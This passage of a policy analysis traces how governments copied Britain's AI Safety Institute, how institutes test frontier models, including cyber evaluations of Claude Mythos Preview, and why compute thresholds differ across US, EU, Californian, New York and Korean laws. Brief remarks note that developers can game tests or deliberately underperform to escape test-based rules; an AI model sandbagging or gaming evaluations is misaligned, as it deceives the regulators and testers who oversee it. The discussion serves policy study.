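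The same preferences explain much less about what the policies contained. Market size does not explain why an institute should test whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, or why a threshold should count arithmetic operations. Some ideas spread against the wishes of the strongest government. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. Yet of the nine state bills on developers' transparency that the German Marshall Fund counted, Republicans had proposed four, Democrats four, and members of both parties one.

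Defenders of the power explanation reply that constraints also affect which designs people propose. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power operates when people keep quiet about an issue because they expect to lose. A British official who knows that the institute needs OpenAI's cooperation has a reason not to draft a compulsory test. Some evidence suggests that people tailor proposals to Washington this way. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to describe joint projects as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and to avoid the term "AI safety".

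The reply is right about some proposals but too broad. If it held generally, countries dependent on the United States would choose voluntary measures. Britain and Japan did, but South Korea, which relies on American troops for its defence, passed a binding law. The United States depends on nobody for frontier models, yet its institute, like Britain's, had no regulatory powers. Fear of Washington can't explain why Britain's institute began without legal powers, because in November 2023 the Biden administration was encouraging allies to build institutes. Dependence on the AI companies might explain it.

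Self-censorship also leaves few documents behind, so it is easy to suspect whenever a policy is mild. Drafts showing that ministers removed a duty because they expected an American reaction would be good evidence. The nearest known case is the delayed British bill, where the duty reached the planning stage before Washington's preferences slowed it down. The idea predated the Trump administration's pressure. Blair and Hague suggested in June 2023 that the law might one day require companies to hand over their code.

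## Did other governments copy the British safety institute or only its name?

Other countries' institutes are hard to compare with the British original because its purpose changed within months of its first funding. On 24 April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to build Britain's own AI capabilities and spread the technology through the economy. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. They also promised to prioritise safety, mainly because they thought businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

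On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and asked him to focus on safety research before the autumn summit. Hogarth, a technology investor, agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The work on public services and national capability stayed in the technology department, so the institute that foreign ministers saw at Bletchley covered only part of the work the government had first planned to fund.

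### Pay, speed and the lack of legal power

Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines under an outside chair with unusual freedom to make decisions. Hogarth's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. The idea of a small expert team with a direct line to the prime minister came from Britain's pandemic response, though it may have looked novel to foreigners. Ministers had announced that reporting line in April, two months before Blair and Hague recommended something similar.

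When Hogarth arrived, a department of about 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, a doctoral student who had paused his degree. In his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth called the group "a start-up inside government" and said its combined frontier experience had grown from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years. Combined experience is a generous measure of a team that had published little, but some of the recruits came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by the following May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

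To attract them, the government paid far above normal civil service rates. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 in November 2023, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a later job advert, offers researchers a base salary plus a "technical allowance", which at the top level adds £70,395 to a base of £74,605. In 2026 DSIT, the institute's parent department, advertised the director's job at £100,000, so the best-paid researchers could earn £45,000 more than the director.

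Hogarth also brought in outside experts. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, helped to assess risks before the summit. A RAND team also helped, and it included Jeff Alstott, who had written the licensing plan that circulated in Washington that spring.

The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed testing as the institute's first function, ahead of research and the exchange of information. The early tests would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards and the loss of human control. But ministers wrote that the institute was "not a regulator". It would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model and would not declare any system safe. They were cautious because tests can miss some of what a model can do.

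The lack of legal power also had practical advantages. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argue that it kept such institutes small, quick and out of political fights over an economically important industry.

Ministers treated £100 million as an initial investment in the institute and promised to repeat its 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Comparisons often understate this funding by giving it as £100 million until 2030.

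### What the other governments built

Most of the figures in the table are for 2024. They come from IAPS and from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. The last column uses Dolowitz and Marsh's degrees of transfer.

| Body | Start | Host | Money or staff | Regulatory powers | Tests frontier models itself? | Degree of transfer |
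|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Technology department | £100 million at first; over 30 technical staff by May 2024 | None | Yes | The original |
| US | November 2023 | NIST | $10 million for 2024–25; about a dozen staff | None | Yes, by agreement with companies | Emulation |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | None | No; planned to use partners' work | Combination |
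| Singapore | Centre from 2022, named as institute in May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up the centre | None | Some | Combination |
| Canada | Funding announced April 2024 | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | None | Expected to rely on partners | Emulation |
| South Korea | Announced May 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No detail by September 2024 | None | Unclear | Emulation, tentatively |
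| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the AI Act | Has the legal power to | Inspiration at most |
| France | July 2024 | Two national research bodies | Unclear | None | Develops tests | Inspiration |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | – | None | Unclear | Emulation, tentatively |

None of the eight is a copy of the British institute. The American institute shared Britain's focus on advanced models and its lack of legal power, but it belonged to a standards agency that had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, before the British taskforce existed. It also brought more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations into a consortium to help write guidance, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International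 Studies. The institute's budget was less than a tenth of Britain's initial fund, and Congress had to renew it every year. If the Americans borrowed at all, emulation is the best label. IAPS notes that analysts usually credit Britain with the idea. However, officials from the two governments had talked before either announcement.

Japan adopted the British institute's name and subject but not its laboratory. The Japanese institute said it would not do its own research and development, and IAPS expected it to use other institutes' evaluations. The institute also published a guide matching Japan's AI guidelines for business to the American risk framework, so it combined British and American approaches. Dolowitz and Marsh might call the transfer incomplete, since testing was central to the British design. The choice was still reasonable, because Japan would have struggled to get early access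 to foreign AI models.

Singapore gave the name to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, which had opened in 2022. The government agreed to develop testing tools with the British institute on the day it launched, and designated the centre as Singapore's own safety institute six months later. The Centre for Future Generations credits the Singaporean institute with having already red-teamed a frontier model (attacked it to find its weaknesses), while IAPS thought there was too little information to say whether the Digital Trust Centre had really changed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has kept its own interests. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), its staff argue for more work on the finished applications that people use, which matters more to a country that mostly buys frontier models than to one that builds them.

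Canada's approach fits emulation, because it created a separate institute with a name and purpose similar to the British one's. The two countries signed an early partnership, which Britain announced in May 2024, but in October IAPS could still find no public updates on the Canadian institute's work.

The labels for South Korea and Australia are based mostly on the institutes' names and the dates they were announced. South Korea announced its institute at the summit it was hosting. Australia announced its AI Safety Institute after Britain had dropped "safety" from the name of its own.

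The EU AI Office is the clearest case of a body that other governments counted as an institute although its purpose, enforcing the AI Act, was different. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission gave the office its institute duties only when governments agreed to form the network. The think tank doubted that the office could do both jobs, and compared its hiring speed with that of the British and American bodies. Britain published a progress report and named senior researchers 81 days after appointing Hogarth, and the Americans hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety 74 days after naming their leadership. After 104 days, the EU office had no chief scientist and no head of its safety unit. The comparison is a little unfair, because the office was also preparing to regulate a whole market, but it does suggest that the office's legal authority did not make up for its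 lack of staff.

France built its counterpart on a national computer science institute and a measurement laboratory, and gave innovation more weight than the British had. Britain prompted the French effort but perhaps influenced it little otherwise, as the French digital minister's remarks at Bletchley had suggested.

### What the first institutes shared on paper

IAPS found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies inside government that had no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. Each planned to do research, help develop standards and cooperate with other countries. Evaluations connected all three, since an institute can, for example, publish a test as research, then propose it as a standard and run it again with a foreign partner.

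The British, American and Japanese institutes looked more alike in their mandates than in practice. By October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on evaluations, while the American institute had detailed plans and the Japanese institute had a description of its role.

The criticisms that IAPS records apply to the British design as much as to its imitators. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI's effects on society, argued that companies can game tests, and that testing a model in isolation misses harms that depend on where people use it. Singapore's interest in testing whole applications partly answers the second criticism. Others, mainly American interest groups, feared that a focus on safety would harm competitiveness.

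IAPS also worried that the institutes would duplicate the work of existing standards organisations and of each other. If every new institute ran the same general tests, each would add less than the last. Araujo and colleagues suggested that countries specialise, with Japan, for example, working on the governance of computing power because of its role in making chips. Some duplication is useful, though, because a result is more credible when two institutes reach it separately, and a small network that relies on one set of tests will miss whatever those tests miss.

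The most serious criticism is that an institute that needs companies' cooperation may go easy on them, and that its existence may persuade politicians that they can do without a law. Britain's delayed AI bill is consistent with this concern, though pressure from Washington could also explain the delay. IAPS recommended leaving regulation to other agencies so that the institutes could stay on good terms with companies while advising the regulators, but this works only if those agencies have the power to regulate.

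### What the institutes passed to each other

The British institute produced one thing that foreigners could copy whole, a software library called Inspect for running tests on AI models. The institute made it free for anyone to use in spring 2024. Testers can use it to give different models the same tasks and score the answers in the same way. Hogarth hoped that open software would help institutions in different countries coordinate. Such software includes practical decisions that a summit declaration leaves out, such as how to run a task and record the result. Singapore nonetheless developed its own testing tool, Moonshot.

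Joint testing began on a small scale. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the British institute tested the model and shared the results with the Americans. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments had agreed at the Seoul summit in May to form a network of safety institutes, but sources differ on who deserves credit for it. CSIS says that Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, launched it, while Hogarth announced in his progress report that month that the British wanted to build one. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not join at the launch.

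At their first meeting, in San Francisco that November, members promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what that should mean for the British and American institutes. She thought they should freely share testing standards, software and lessons about how to build an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, because instructions for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals. Pre-release test results should normally stay with close allies, because a leak could reveal trade secrets and companies might then stop cooperating. If she is right, relying on companies to grant access voluntarily limits what the institutes can tell each other as well as what they can test.

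The network has since developed much as one would expect from her scheme. In December 2025 members met in San Diego and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator for 2026. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of the American institute's existing efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

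The first best-practice document followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers who use existing tests that a computer can mark, often using another language model. Testers should first decide why they are running a test and define exactly what it should measure, then check that the test suits that purpose. A test is of little use for comparing the best models if they all score near the top, and a model may do well on public questions only because it saw them in training. Testers should also compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements.

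A prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do, so giving every model the same prompt may be less fair than it looks. The network recommends always marking answers in the same way, but letting prompts vary when the aim is to find the most a model can achieve. It calls this search "capability elicitation" and notes that the Americans call it "performance optimisation".

That small difference in vocabulary helps show how the guide came about. The drafters openly built on NIST's draft guidance but didn't adopt its term. They also cited Singapore's advice on testing applications, a British article on marking long answers and the EU's code of practice. According to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the new Australian institute contributed too. The guide is a combination in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense, and many of its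 parts can be traced through the documents, which is rarely possible for the institutes themselves.

More than a year and a half after the launch in San Francisco, however, the members had agreed in detail only on how to run the simplest kind of test. The guide doesn't cover attacks on a model's safeguards or studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, and it doesn't fully cover AI agents that carry out long tasks. Those are the tests most relevant to the dangers that ministers discussed at Bletchley. The guide also doesn't explain how to interpret results. The members intend to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

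### What access to a model yields

The British institute has depended on company promises from the beginning. In June 2023 the leading developers promised to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, and the institute's work would depend on such access, according to its founding paper. By early 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release. In April the press reported that companies were not cooperating, which the institute denied.

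Companies may have several reasons to agree. IAPS suggests that they fear stricter rules if they refuse. CSIS compares the institutes to the American agency that crash-tests cars, whose ratings manufacturers use in their advertising. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, though the think tank presents this as anecdote. The hiring policy probably helped too, since companies may be more willing to show unreleased models to people who used to work in the industry.

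Under this arrangement, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking abilities. Marta Granados Hernández writes in *Bandwidth*, the online journal of the Washington think tank CEPA, that the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week. She was a Google policy fellow at the time, and the institute also tests Google's models.

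The institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In attack simulations, it has to link many steps together, as a real intruder would. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the exercises and significant improvement on the simulations. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, notes that the institute had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models. A government that had started testing that spring could have described the model but would have had much less basis for judging how much it had improved on earlier ones.

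Those comparisons also let the institute revise its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A newer version of Mythos completed every attack simulation the institute had at the time.

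Access let Britain publish an independent assessment of a model that most governments could not examine. Sometimes access also leads a company to change its product. The institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA's article reports that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. But OpenAI chose to fix them, just as Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview. Access can also end without any change in British policy, as the dispute with Washington in September 2026 showed.

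### Which explanation fits the institutes?

Officials probably did the most to spread the label. Singapore and Canada made agreements with the British before they had much of an institute, and Australia belonged to the network for a year before announcing one. A government that has promised to send an institute to a meeting has a good reason to create one or rename an existing body. This looks more like imitation than learning, but it doesn't explain what the institutes did afterwards.

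Researchers had more influence over the work itself, at least in London and Washington. Outside specialists helped the British taskforce prepare its first tests. Christiano had joined the taskforce's advisory board by September 2023, seven months before he became head of AI safety at the American institute. His work for both institutions is stronger evidence of influence than a shared name, although nobody has documented which tests he changed. The expert network explains less about Japan, where the government took up AI safety without setting up a laboratory.

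AI companies supported the institutes from the start. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI praised the British one on the day it opened. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that asked Congress to establish the American one in law. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had all fought binding rules elsewhere, so the design evidently suited them. Their support doesn't show that they invented it, and the British founding documents point to the Vaccine Taskforce as the source of the institute's form. The companies' main contribution was to decide how much access the institute had.

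Market size and state power explain how the institutes divided the work better than they explain why the institutes existed. The United States and Britain were home to leading laboratories and did most of the early testing, while Japan and probably Canada planned to rely on them. But the EU had by far the strongest legal powers and still took longer than Britain to hire safety specialists. Singapore had little power over any developer, yet it had red-teamed a frontier model by September 2024. A government's willingness to pay for experts and let them work quickly seems to have mattered separately from its power over companies, and other governments copied that part of the British design least.

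## Why did governments set compute thresholds, and why do the numbers differ?

A legislature can copy a compute threshold more easily than it can set up a safety institute, which takes money and people. Thresholds are also easier to trace, because their figures and wording can be compared with those in earlier laws. Biden's executive order, California, New York and South Korea all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU set it at 10²⁵, a tenth as high.

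### What the number measures

Developers train a language model by showing it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. They can estimate the training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the six. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

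6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold but well under half the US one, so whether one of the best-known models of 2024 counted depended on which threshold was used.

According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

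Their paper also explains in detail why compute suits lawmakers. A company can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and it needs an accurate estimate to budget for the chips. The firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could avoid rules based on test results by deliberately doing badly on the test, but using less compute to stay under a threshold would normally make its model worse.

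Compute also loosely tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss usually comes with greater capability, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Because each link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Finally, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, under optimistic price assumptions. A university laboratory or start-up would rarely spend that much on one model.

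### From the executive order to the state laws

Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming they did. The order did not require red-teaming, although a company that did none would have looked careless.

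The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10²³, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ set for general-purpose models. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so a single threshold would have missed them. But they doubt that compute is a good guide in biology, because data quality matters more there and many developers could reach a low threshold. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the lower threshold, while no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above the higher one.

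The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to show that the model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose and that its provider therefore has the Act's basic documentation duties.

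The clauses that set the American and European thresholds give no reason for either number. Heim and Koessler infer a reason for each by comparing the threshold with the models that existed when it was chosen. The American threshold was just above the largest models of the time, so it would cover only the next generation, whose abilities nobody could yet know. The European threshold fell within the range of existing frontier models and covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, if outside estimates of their compute were right. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

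The different duties attached to the thresholds may also explain why the numbers differ, though this is only an inference. The American order required information about models that did not exist yet, while the EU was writing permanent rules for a market where people were already using GPT-4. A European threshold of 10²⁶ would have left the new chapter on systemic risk with no models to regulate when it took effect.

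California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, adopted the federal compute threshold and added a cost test. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. For companies that modified a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. A California Assembly analysis cited the $100 million test as evidence that the bill was not onerous. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cost test could have excluded a model above the compute threshold.

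SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, replaced the cost test with one based on company revenue. A California Assembly committee first limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening small start-ups. According to the California Assembly analysis of a later version, legislators raised the figure to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. In the final law, any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", but the most demanding duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

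New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes what appears to be this version, with additional cost tests of about $100 million for a large model and $5 million for some smaller ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, in a form that the German Marshall Fund found almost identical to California's law.

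South Korea's AI Basic Act left the threshold to a presidential decree, which also set it at 10²⁶. A system above the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must then assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and prepare for incidents.

| Law | Compute line | Added test | Main duties above the line |
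|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological data | None | Report training plans, security and red-teaming results |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None, and the Commission can designate smaller models | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut down |
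| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Cost tests in the version the legislature passed | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea's decree (2026) | 10²⁶ | Advanced technology and serious, widespread risk | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents |

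CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says Biden's order inspired the high compute thresholds in American state bills. The wording is stronger evidence for this than the number. The order covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". SB 53's definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, uses the same words, while the EU's clause mentions only floating-point operations. Most AI training uses floating-point operations, so two drafters are unlikely to have both mentioned integer operations in the same phrase by chance.

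California's legislators added to the borrowed clause by also counting the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, later stages in which developers adapt a model and reward it for doing tasks well. They may have combined the American number with the EU's counting method, since the EU had already decided to include compute for later improvements. They could also have thought of it themselves, because reinforcement learning was important by 2025, and SB 53 does not mention the compute for generating artificial training data, which the EU includes.

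### A first filter, and the case against it

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out the models that companies and regulators need to examine more closely. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards the models need. Risks that have little to do with a model's size, such as copyright infringement or biased hiring software, need other rules.

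Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant is above a set level before it starts a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly EU users. The number of users is easy to check, and a platform of that size is worth examining, although crossing the threshold does not in itself make it dangerous.

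Compute thresholds can also help governments gather evidence they lack. In his veto message, Newsom asked for AI rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that companies hold much of the evidence and may not publish it, so a government that waits for proof may never get it. They want the first rules to make developers produce information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. A crude compute threshold is easier to justify if it triggers a reporting requirement rather than a ban.

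Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and techniques let small models outperform larger ones. In her view, governments that set a threshold therefore claim to know more than anyone does about which abilities appear at which scale. She concluded that thresholds, as governments had designed them, were likely to fail.

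Heim and Koessler thought this lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They accepted that greater efficiency would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually. They also doubted that improvements after the main training run would let a model "leapfrog" rivals trained with far more compute.

Both sides regard compute as a poor measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for a first filter. A first filter can tolerate false alarms, because a harmless model above the threshold creates some paperwork for its developer. A dangerous model below the threshold is a much bigger problem, because it may not have to be examined at all. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds therefore depends on whether leading models stay above them.

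### What happened to the line by 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, because Kaplan said only "most".

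A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, so it is exempt from the duties that apply to each new frontier model. But the law also covers companies, and Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of the models Kaplan described, though he said many had used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

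Efficiency gains of this size also weaken proposals that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, a worry the LessWrong post raises about international agreements. A developer that can build a frontier model with less compute may be able to do so on an unmonitored cluster.

A simple calculation shows how fast a fixed line ages. Suppose that training becomes six times as efficient each year, roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The compute needed to reach a given level of capability after t years is then:

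C(t) = C(0) / 6ᵗ

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A developer could then train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, and match one that had needed 10²⁶, the American threshold, fifteen months earlier. If efficiency only tripled each year, closing that gap would take about 25 months.

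At the same sixfold yearly rate, training would become about 260 times as efficient between Biden's order in October 2023 and December 2026. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations at the time of the order would then take about 4 × 10²³. This figure is probably too low, because some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a method saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small developer might therefore gain much less than sixfold each year.

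Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run has held up less well than their general defence of compute thresholds. They argued that scaling laws described only that run, that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and that every small modification would require a new count. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, but it lends support to the EU's and California's decision to count training after the main run.

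Neither law's count includes the compute a model uses to work on tasks after release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI compared how much text AI agents had to process to solve 289 software and hacking tasks, and found that tasks that take people longer also require more compute from the agent. The same trained model can therefore do more for a user who pays for a longer attempt, and a threshold based on training compute does not account for this difference.

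A fixed threshold can also become too strict over time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more developers will cross California's threshold as investment grows and computing technology improves. Falling prices alone would cause this slowly. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a given training run to a tenth in about seven years. Growing budgets have a faster effect, since the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year.

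A compute threshold can miss capable models from efficient developers and cover ordinary models from well-funded ones. A higher threshold would miss more of the capable models, and a lower one would cover more of the ordinary ones.

This dilemma reached Congress in October 2026, when a draft AI safety bill leaked. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. The draft set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he said the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷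 FLOPs (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

Kaplan's disclosure, four days later, weakens that comparison. If many of Anthropic's leading models used less than 10²⁶ operations, they exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted them. Anthropic proposed a threshold low enough to cover its own models, which is some evidence against the charge that it was targeting competitors. The evidence is limited because Anthropic already does much of what such a law would require. Sacks's worry about start-ups is valid for any fixed threshold, though a revenue test like California's would address most of it.

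### Revising the number or replacing it

Most of these laws provided for updating the threshold as it became outdated. Biden's order required the commerce secretary to set the technical conditions and update them regularly, with 10²⁶ applying in the meantime. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, although only the legislature could have changed the $100 million test.

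SB 53 has the weakest of these arrangements. Early drafts let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but legislators replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, fifteen months after Newsom signed the law. At sixfold annual progress, a tenfold gap could close in that time, before anyone has formally proposed a new threshold.

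Even with a faster procedure, regulators would have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler list reasons to lower it, mainly efficiency gains, and reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers are harmless. To decide, regulators need good evidence about what models at each scale can do.

Capability tests would supply that evidence, and in principle they are a better trigger because they measure something closer to the danger. But nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet, and they are getting harder to do well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that specialises in such tests, reach that conclusion in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) about tests of the abilities most relevant to automating AI research. If specialists are struggling, a law that relied on capability tests alone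 would give developers a lot of room to argue that they are exempt.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing models by pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text at the end of the first stage of training. Developers would agree on common loss limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss was a better measure than compute because it reflects efficiency gains, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

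Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities when released. A developer also knows its model's final loss only after paying for the training, whereas it can calculate compute in advance.

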